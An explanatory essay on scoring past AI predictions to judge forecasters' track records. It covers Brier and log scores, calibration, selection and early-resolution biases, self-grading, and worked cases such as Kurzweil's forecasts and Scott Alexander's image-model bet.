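# Scoring past AI predictions to judge forecasters' track records

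## How an old AI forecast is resolved and scored

Retrospective scoring means comparing past forecasts with what happened and grading the forecasters on how close they came. The most important claims about AI, such as whether it will escape human control, concern future events, so nobody can check them yet. But many of the people who make those claims have been forecasting AI for years, and some of their older forecasts can now be checked. Those forecasts and their outcomes make up a forecaster's track record, which someone deciding whom to believe can at least consult.

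People already use forecasters' track records to argue about AI. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen asking how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, a question many people raise as grounds for doubting sweeping claims about AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will probably end in catastrophe, and describes his earlier beliefs about technology as dramatic and overconfident. Both arguments assume that accuracy on old questions carries over to later and larger ones, which nobody can test without meaningful grades for the old forecasts.

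To grade forecasts, someone collects them, sets the criteria for counting each as right or wrong, and resolves them, which means using those criteria to decide what the outcome was. The remaining arithmetic is easier. They apply a scoring rule and compare the result with a baseline, which is the score a simple prediction like "nothing changes" or "the trend continues" would have received.

### From an old text to a question with an answer

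Even collecting the predictions requires judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked language models to extract the predictions from one newspaper article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17, depending on the run, while o1, a stronger model, found between 12 and 17. Human readers must also decide whether an aside is a forecast and whether two linked claims count once or twice, and each decision changes the denominator of any hit rate.

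The criteria for resolving a forecast are even harder. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) investigated how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He looked for studies that had graded large collections of such forecasts, commissioned a new one, and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies.

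Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to score. A 1980 forecast put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 forecast that weather forecasts would become "reliable" between 1972 and 1988 is harder to score because it didn't define how accurate they had to be. Another 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a program that only does well on IQ tests would count, or one that beats people at chess. If beating people at chess counts, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. On most other readings, it was false in 2000.

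Precise wording doesn't help graders score a forecast if nobody kept the right numbers. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The two sources the graders found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Muehlhauser also complains that most forecasters attached no degree of confidence to their predictions, or only words like "likely". Without percentages, a hit rate has no clear meaning, because getting half the calls right looks fine for someone who put 50% on each and terrible for someone who put 90% on each. He adds that most exercises allow no comparison with a baseline, and that few had any plan to check the answers, which makes it doubtful that the forecasters had much reason to try hard. Even where one method did better than another, the studies could rarely show why. The best-run tournaments, by the psychologist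 Philip Tetlock, mostly covered shorter horizons, such as one to six months in the Good Judgment Project.

When a forecast is vague, a later grader can choose an interpretation, but that choice can affect the score more than the forecast does. The programmer Dan Luu graded nine predictions that the software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Luu gave Yegge 4.5 out of 9 when reading the predictions as written, but thought 7 or 8 would be fair if Yegge got credit for being right about the general direction.

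### Scoring stated probabilities

If forecasters did state probabilities, the scoring itself is simple. Suppose there are $N$ questions, a forecaster gave probability $p_i$ to question $i$, and the outcome $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average squared gap:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

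The log score looks only at the probability $q_i$ that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened, so $q_i = p_i$ if the event occurred and $1-p_i$ if it didn't:

$$\text{Log score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 q_i$$

Higher log scores are better, and the maximum is zero. The unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident errors. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens loses one point on the Brier score and an infinite amount on the log score.

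Both are *proper* scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes an event has probability $b$ and reports $p$ expects a score of $b(1-p)^2+(1-b)p^2$. The derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-b)$, so the minimum is at $p=b$. With the unsquared gap, the expected score is $b(1-p)+(1-b)p$, which is linear in $p$, so someone who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%. Muehlhauser found that some of the old studies used scoring rules with this kind of defect.

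Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: things given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. To measure it, sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability $p_k$, count the $n_k$ forecasts in each group, and find the fraction $f_k$ that came true. Calibration error is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,(p_k-f_k)^2$$

An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points, and 0.04 to a gap of 20.

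Good calibration is not the same as knowing anything. Muehlhauser's example is a person who gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin, and who will be beautifully calibrated forever. The Brier score splits up in a way that makes the point exact. Writing $\bar f$ for the fraction of all the events that happened,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-f_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar f)^2 \;+\; \bar f(1-\bar f)$$

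The middle term measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. The coin forecaster doesn't separate them at all and scores 0.25. The last term depends only on the questions, which is one reason raw Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly. For example, someone who forecasts rare events can score close to zero by saying "no" every time.

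One common measure of skill compares a forecaster with a simple baseline, using $1-\text{Brier}/\text{Brier}_{\text{baseline}}$, which is positive only if the forecaster beat the baseline. Muehlhauser suggests using a poll of educated people taken at the time, or a straight-line extrapolation of the past trend. For Tetlock's questions, which offered two or three exhaustive answers, random guessing would be an adequate baseline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual forecasters in its 2022 tournament failed to outperform either a forecast of no change or one that continued the past trend.

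### A worked example: gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasters in that tournament predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments, had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

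| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 |
| Log score, in bits | −5.44 | −3.54 |

Both groups had similar Brier scores, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. Their log scores differ by 1.9 bits, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of $2^{1.9}$, or about 3.7. This is the ratio of the probabilities they gave, 8.6% and 2.3%. A reader who began with even odds on which group had the better probability for this question should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, or about 79%.

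That is a real but modest update, and the question's lopsidedness limits it further. Had no AI won gold in time, the superforecasters would have outscored the experts by only 0.1 bits. The experts therefore stood to gain a lot from a rare event and lose very little otherwise. A group that always gives higher probabilities will seem insightful whenever an unlikely event happens, so we need many questions to distinguish that habit from insight.

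The number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart depends on how different their forecasts are. Suppose events in some class happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first gains an average of 0.031 bits per question over the second, so it takes about 107 independent questions to build up odds of 10 to 1 in the first forecaster's favour. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong relative performance, measured over many questions so that luck matters less.

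The word "independent" matters here, because AI questions rarely are. The same tournament had three other questions on AI benchmarks, and on each the experts gave the actual result between 2.2 and 3.5 times the superforecasters' probability. Multiply all four ratios together and the odds for the experts come to about 65 to 1. But one fact, that language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected, lies behind all four results. If the four questions amount to one question asked four ways, the honest figure is nearer to 4 than to 65. A standard correction treats $n$ scores with average correlation $\rho$ as worth

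$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions count as fewer than two.

### When nobody stated a probability

Most AI forecasts come without numbers, so the usual summary is a hit rate. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is unusually open about its own. Each edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025, its team counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. Half credit makes a larger difference for the ten forecasts from 2025, which produced two hits, five partials and three misses. It raises that year's score from 20% to 45%.

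Whether 48% is a good score depends on how likely the predicted events were. If the typical call had a 20% chance of coming true, we would expect about 14 hits from 69, and the team's 33 is excellent. If the typical call had a 60% chance, we would expect about 41, more than the team got. The team argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its calls are for unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. This seems right, but the tally doesn't include an estimate of how likely each call was, so readers have to supply their own. The one-year deadline also means that some good calls count as misses. In 2023 the team predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which didn't happen within the year but did happen later.

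Some forecasts with deadlines are easier to check than others. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents, which a grader can look up. It also predicts that an agent whose underlying model is unchanged will fail half as often on unfamiliar jobs after a month of working for customers. The grade for that forecast depends heavily on which agent and jobs are chosen and who counts the failures.

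Readers can also draw different lessons from the same hit rate. In one assessment, about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were judged accurate. Muehlhauser interpreted the forecasts as made with 90–95% confidence and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, preferred to consider overconfidence separately from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, and he thought they could.

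For his own attempt, Karnofsky commissioned the small firm Arb Research to grade the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for having been right. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, searched them for predictions and scored those with help from contractors. Its rubric rates each prediction's correctness and difficulty. Correctness is 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for unambiguously right. Difficulty is 1 for something already generally known, 2 for expert consensus, 3 for a speculative prediction that is on trend, 4 for one that is above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 for a prescient prediction with no trend to go on.

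Karnofsky's figures for predictions at least 30 years out show that the difficulty scale is useful. These percentages exclude ambiguous cases.

| | All predictions correct | Difficulty 4 or 5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Heinlein's hit rate across all predictions is somewhat lower than the others'. He does very poorly on the difficult ones, and Karnofsky noticed that many of Heinlein's hits were predictions like the absence of time travel.

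Multiplying correctness by difficulty gives each prediction a score from 0 to 10, which Arb called "smartness". The score favors correct predictions about things others hadn't considered. A correct prediction earns 10 if it was prescient (difficulty 5) and 2 if it was common knowledge. A near miss at difficulty 5 earns 5, more than the 4 for a correct prediction that matched expert consensus. Asimov averaged 2.50, according to Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which applies the same rubric to a scenario by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

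The rubric also rewards gambling. Wrong predictions score zero, so a difficulty-5 prediction with a 25% chance of success is worth 2.5 points on average, while a certainty at difficulty 1 is worth 2. A forecaster who wants a high smartness score therefore does better by making bold guesses, even if most of them fail. If forecasters stated probabilities, a proper scoring rule would remove that incentive, because it would treat a bold guess stated at 25% as a 25% guess. I think Spicer is right that a Brier score makes no sense for predictions made without probabilities, but the rubric's scores measure how interesting a forecaster's correct predictions were more than how far to rely on the next forecast.

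### A bet on image models

Bets avoid some of these problems because the two sides have to agree on terms before they know the answer. One of the best-documented bets in AI began in June 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander was using DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It could draw everything in a request but kept combining the parts wrongly, putting the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Alexander expected such problems to go away within "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought solving them would take something close to full human-level AI, and offered to bet. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander explained that he was relying on a pattern in which critics name a task they say requires real understanding, and a bigger model does it a year or two later.

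Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms. On June 1, 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
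- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would get ten tries at each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if at least one of the ten tries was correct "in every particular" for three of the prompts. Otherwise, Vitor would win $100. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, would judge any dispute.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He credited Google's Imagen with the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced the humans with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer". In the same post, he had denied DALL-E 2 credit for the farmer prompt because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral, not inside it. The ten-try rule was easier to apply. Another Google model, Parti, got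 a third prompt right on the eleventh image, so he scored it two out of five.

Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its own graders to judge the Imagen pictures. Nine approved the best cat. They split five to five on the best llama, because some saw a globe near the animal's rump where Alexander saw a bell on its tail. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Surge concluded that only the cat clearly passed, and Alexander agreed to wait.

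Surge's next check, in January 2024, gave OpenAI's DALL-E 3 two out of five. A 2022 question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, asked whether a model would pass in 2023 to the satisfaction of Surge's head, Edwin Chen. The community forecast was 90% and the question resolved No, for a Brier score of 0.81. Forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would be. In 2025, Alexander gave three out of five to pictures that Google's Imagen 3 had made in December 2024, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the model four.

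On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o, which got all five right. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the ball as red given the yellow tint of the whole picture. Vitor also conceded, but complained that Alexander had behaved badly, partly by changing the terms to get around the models' limitations. Alexander reported this complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*. In a later account, he wrote that both sides had agreed to use robots in the prompts.

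This bet could be resolved because it named a judge and a date in advance. Muehlhauser notes that a named human judge can make almost any vague forecast checkable, though this has drawbacks. The wording alone would not have been enough, because "correct in every particular" doesn't settle whether an orange ball counts as red. It also mattered that the man who claimed victory early stood to win the bet.

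Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputes what the win proves about AI. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he grants that Alexander won on the specifics but denies that handling five prompts amounts to mastering composition. He also objects that developers can train on publicly known examples. Alexander answered that GPT-4o handles fresh prompts of about the same difficulty, which is the right kind of evidence against the training objection. He had already reported that it failed a harder prompt that combined a fox, a newspaper, a basketball, a raven and a key in one scene.

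The win is weaker evidence of Alexander's skill than three years of argument might suggest. An even-money bet shows only that he put his chances above half and Vitor put them below. If their probabilities were 60% and 40%, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. If they were 95% and 10%, it is 9.5, but nobody recorded the actual numbers. The bet also gave Alexander more time than he expected to need. His prediction of "a few months" was wrong by Surge's grading, and so was his guess in *My Bet* that DALL-E 3 would solve all of these problems in a year or two. He was right about the direction of progress but expected it too soon, and the bet scored only whether it happened by 2025.

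A long run of wins would be better evidence, though it still matters who picks the bets. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 out of 23 bets. Luu points out that Caplan did this largely by waiting for people to say something rash and then taking the safe side. Luu argues that this method will never predict a big change until the change is already very likely.

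## How the choice of forecasts and graders distorts a record

Caplan chose which bets to enter. People who look back at old forecasts have even more freedom, because they already know how things turned out. They decide whose record to examine, which forecasts to include, what cutoff date to use and who does the grading. Any of these choices can make an ordinary record look very good or very bad, even if everyone reports the forecasts accurately.

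### Picking forecasters after the event

After a surprising event, people look for someone who predicted it, and if enough people were making predictions they will usually find one. Suppose 200 people each make ten calls by flipping a coin. The chance that a given person gets nine or more right is

$$\frac{10+1}{2^{10}}\approx 1.07\%$$

so about two of the 200 will manage it. The chance that at least one does is $1-(1-0.0107)^{200}$, or about 88%. On their next ten calls, these stars will average five right.

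If two of the 200 can forecast and get 80% of their calls right, each has a 38% chance of getting nine or more. On average, 0.75 skilled people and 2.1 lucky ones will reach that mark, so a high scorer picked out of the crowd has about a 26% chance of being skilled. But if a reader had singled out a forecaster beforehand and thought that person as likely to be skilled as not, the same score should move the reader from 50% to 97%, because a skilled person is 35 times as likely as a coin-flipper to get nine or more right.

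The remedy is to choose the forecasters before looking at outcomes. Luu did this for half of his study, taking his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. All of them did badly. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the consultant Patrick Dixon 10%, and found several others too vague to score. For contrast, he then picked some good forecasters from memory, including Yegge and Caplan. Luu admits that this second group may be biased. He concludes that the good forecasters had deep knowledge of their subjects. This seems plausible, but to test it he would need to know how many equally knowledgeable people were wrong. He mentions one, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

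Picking famous forecasts causes a similar problem. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's. Cases like these help us work out how to judge a forecast, but we can't use them to estimate how often AI forecasts come true.

Sceptics can benefit from hindsight too. For an earlier Open Philanthropy review, Muehlhauser (2016) read two early critics of AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not get far, and Muehlhauser found him largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, had argued in 1961 that one of Gödel's theorems rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser gave up on Taube's book after four chapters. A grader who checked only whether progress was slower than the optimists hoped would credit both men.

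### Picking which forecasts to remember

Muehlhauser investigated the common argument that we should expect today's AI forecasts to be too optimistic because researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines. He tracked down many of the original forecasts and read them in context. He concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate the hype in the best-known quotations.

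One of these comes from Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs like operating earth-moving equipment or serving others face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. This defence only partly works, because Simon was talking about *comparative* advantage, which leaves people some jobs even if machines can do all of them, and he presented the limits as economic rather than technological. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

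There is a stronger case against a famous quotation from Marvin Minsky, another founder. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The journalist also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that a robot which could barely get down a straight corridor was fit to roam the moon for months. Minsky later said that his range had been four to four hundred years, though the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found for this dates from 1981. A careful grader would leave the *Life* quotation out. Minsky's record looks over-optimistic even without it, because in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

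Even when graders quote accurately, their choice of quotation can change how accurate a forecaster looks. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. A grader who quotes only the first forecast makes Good look 16 years more wrong than one who quotes only the second.

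The famous quotations also leave out people who were less excited. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Opinion may have cooled by then, so the survey doesn't show what the respondents believed in 1960. Muehlhauser notes that most early publications gave no timeline, and that sceptics may have had less motive to write one down.

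In his view, the boom of the early 1980s, which people often count as a second false alarm, was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. The forecasts he examined included only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating trends in computing power. If he is right, there was only one big episode of over-optimism about human-level AI, which is a much weaker reason to distrust current forecasts than a long series of such episodes would be.

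That collection has its own selection problem. Contractors assembled it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. About 70% of its 65 forecasts came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with different social networks, such as machine learning researchers, would have found quite different forecasts.

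To avoid picking predictions selectively, graders can fix a search rule in advance and count every prediction it turns up. They also need to report any later changes to the list. A regrading of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress, dropped some of the original predictions. Dropping predictions can change the overall score even if the verdicts on the rest stay the same.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel knowingly chose evidence that made Yudkowsky's record look worse. Yudkowsky had begun saying in public that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that people were taking this on trust. Garfinkel called his evidence "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky.

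Two of Garfinkel's six examples are forecasts that failed. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The other examples are harder to score. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement finding the key insights and needing little computing power. AI has since needed enormous amounts of data and hardware, though Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points. Two more are complaints that Yudkowsky treated particular arguments as stronger than they were, which won't persuade anyone who finds those arguments strong. The last is that Yudkowsky never seemed to take these mistakes into account.

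Garfinkel argued in his defence that cherry-picking is normally bad, but fair when someone is already very highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed with the method. He argued that people who break new ground make big claims and get some of them wrong, so lists like Garfinkel's steer readers towards people who say little and have no big failures to collect. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would correct for that and still take his ideas very seriously. Another critic compared the nanotechnology forecast to a typically dumb high school essay.

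Garfinkel didn't accept that comparison. He argued that few people that age devote years of work to a belief that a new technology will soon kill everyone, and that this belief closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one. He also thought that being early to an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of its probability. But he later conceded that he should have explained how he found the examples. He had been reading old documents about the field's history, formed a bad impression of Yudkowsky's record, and written down the cases that immediately came to mind. He also agreed that the post did too little to support its conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky.

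The critics seem right that a list of misses can't measure a track record, because the list would look the same whether the forecaster missed six of a dozen big forecasts or six of a hundred. Garfinkel's examples do count against a narrower claim he kept encountering, that Yudkowsky's record is exceptionally good. It is unclear how much they count, because Yudkowsky expressed his confidence in the two failed dates only as "my own guess" for one and "probably" for the other.

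### Scoring only what has already happened

Many AI forecasts are about when something will happen, and some of those events haven't happened yet. Scoring only the forecasts whose events have happened causes early-resolution bias, which makes forecasters' predicted dates look too late.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. She is perfectly calibrated, so 20 arrive by the end of 2026, and AI is progressing exactly as fast as she predicted. But someone who then looks up her forecasts for only those 20 will find a median of 2030 for each, and may wrongly conclude that AI is progressing faster than she predicted.

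The bias fades slowly as more milestones arrive. At the end of 2030, 50 will have arrived, all by their median dates. Once 80 have arrived, those 50 will still make up about 63% of the arrivals. The share will fall to half only if all 100 eventually arrive.

The remedy is to choose a cut-off date and score all 100 milestones using the probabilities she gave for that date:

$$\text{Brier}=0.2\,(0.2-1)^2+0.8\,(0.2-0)^2=0.16$$

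A forecaster who gives each of 100 milestones a 20% chance of arriving on time has a calibration error of zero if 20 of them do. Scoring only those 20 would give her a Brier score of 0.64. Scoring all 100 can still reveal when a forecaster underestimates the pace of progress. If 40 arrived on time, her Brier score would be 0.28 and her calibration error 0.04.

Question deadlines cause the same problem. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve Yes on any day before then, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline. In 2026, nearly all the resolved questions of this kind will therefore be Yes, and any forecaster who gave them moderate probabilities will look too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, scored some of her own predictions before the year they covered had ended. Readers of scores like these should check how the scorer handled the questions that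 were still open.

Forecasts that something *won't* happen soon have the opposite problem. In *Predictions Scorecard*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks grades dated predictions he made in 2018, some of which say that an event will not happen before a given year. He marks "no earlier than 2019" as accurate if the event has not happened by the end of 2018, and it stays accurate even if the event takes another fifty years. Brooks noticed this and considered adding a separate colour for events that still had not happened years later. He already uses different colours for dates that were too optimistic and too pessimistic, so readers can see which way he errs.

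It also helps to sort forecasts by the date they concern and grade them together, as the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) did after 2025 ended. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection that includes forecasts made in earlier years, is also arranged by target year. In a 2023 entry, Jessica Taylor expected that in 2025 AI would still fail at some word puzzles that people find easy. When 2025 came, she marked herself wrong and said she had underestimated progress. Because she had named the year in advance, her miss is evidence that the forecast was too slow.

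### Letting forecasters grade themselves

Few people have made as many checkable forecasts about technology as Kurzweil. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail, and both he and outside volunteers have graded it. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 (78%) entirely correct, 12 (8%) "essentially correct", 17 (12%) partially correct and 3 (2%) wrong.

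In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the same material into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Nine people volunteered directly. A second group, who rated the predictions through a site called Youtopia, was much harsher. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019.

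| Graders | Year predicted | Predictions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The table counts "essentially correct" and "weakly true" as correct, and "weakly false" as wrong. The volunteers' percentages are shares of all the ratings they gave.

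Kurzweil attributes part of the disagreement to dates. He expected his 12 "essentially correct" predictions to come true within a year or two. He argues that his critics thought such things were decades or centuries away, so a short delay still vindicates him. He says the same about his $20,000 bet with Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test (pass for human in conversation) by 2029. If one passes in 2033, Kapor wins the bet, but Kurzweil would still call his vision essentially correct. That standard is reasonable in an argument about whether something will ever happen, but less helpful to someone who had made plans for 2029.

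Late arrivals explain only a small part of the gap. If those 12 predictions are not counted as correct, Kurzweil's score for himself falls from 86% to 78%, compared with 42% from Armstrong's direct volunteers. Dates that he admits missing by a few years therefore explain about 8 of the 44 percentage points between his original score and theirs. The other 36 mostly reflect how generously each side read the predictions and what each believed about the world in 2009. The gap with the Youtopia group is 56 points, of which dates explain the same 8. This split is rough because the graders divided the book differently. Dates may also matter somewhat more than Kurzweil admits, since some of his "correct" verdicts rely partly on products from 2010, such as the iPad.

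His explanations show how lenient the readings can be. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, including rings and earrings. He marked this correct, citing iPods clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct after counting the printer on a desk and noting that some devices contain more than one computer. For the prediction that "most portable computers do not have keyboards", he counted phones and music players as computers. That reading is easier to defend, because the original passage described devices that make phone calls and give directions.

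Outside graders make mistakes too. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that some volunteers might not know how widespread a technology had become, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's arguments to see whether their ratings changed. This test would help separate errors of fact from disagreements about wording. Kurzweil accuses critics of selection bias and cites one who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones while ignoring nearly all the rest.

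The predictions for 2019 also test the claim that Kurzweil was only slightly early. If everything arrived about three years late, his 20-year predictions should have done roughly as well as his 10-year ones. They did worse, with half of all ratings "false". That fits better with progress being slower than he expected, which would make the delay grow with the horizon, or with many of the predictions being wrong altogether. However, the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were strict about dates. Volunteers were to mark a forecast of a pandemic "in 2018" false or weakly false, but one "around 2018" true or weakly true.

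The score also depended on how someone combined the volunteers' ratings. About 12% of the ratings for 2019 were "true", but Luu objected that this isn't the share of *predictions* that were true. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, tried several rules after removing nine volunteers who had skipped many questions. It counted 3 predictions as true by the mean, 6 by the median and 14 by the most common rating. The reply argues that the mean gives too much weight to a few graders who misread a prediction or get the facts wrong. The most common rating for a prediction about cochlear implants was "true", but many people rated it false, probably because they disagreed about what "widely used" meant.

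A futurist who grades their own work has an obvious interest in the result, and Kurzweil isn't the only one to score highly. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist rated 66% of his own forecasts correct and 22% essentially correct, for a total close to Kurzweil's. In an earlier count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil divided the same book into fewer predictions and put 102 of 108, or 94%, in those two categories. Self-graded scores aren't always high, though. The State of AI Report team gave itself only 48%.

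Under a better procedure, the organizers would decide before grading began which predictions to include, how to grade those that came true late and how to combine the ratings. Several people with no stake in the result would then rate every prediction and publish each rating. As a further check, Arb Research offered a bounty in its study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein to anyone who found a wrongly graded prediction.

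## Graded scenarios and models: Kokotajlo, Cotra and Aschenbrenner

Few AI forecasts are graded that carefully. Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the best-known records in the field, and much of its reputation comes from a grading that took one person about an hour. In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story covering each year from 2022 to 2026. He started from the present and guessed what would plausibly happen next, one year at a time. The story is a scenario forecast, which describes one possible future in detail without giving probabilities, and Kokotajlo didn't expect all of it to come true.

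### What 2026 looked like from 2021

Spicer graded the claims for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, using Arb's scales for correctness and difficulty. Spicer relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*.

| Year | Claims | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
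|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

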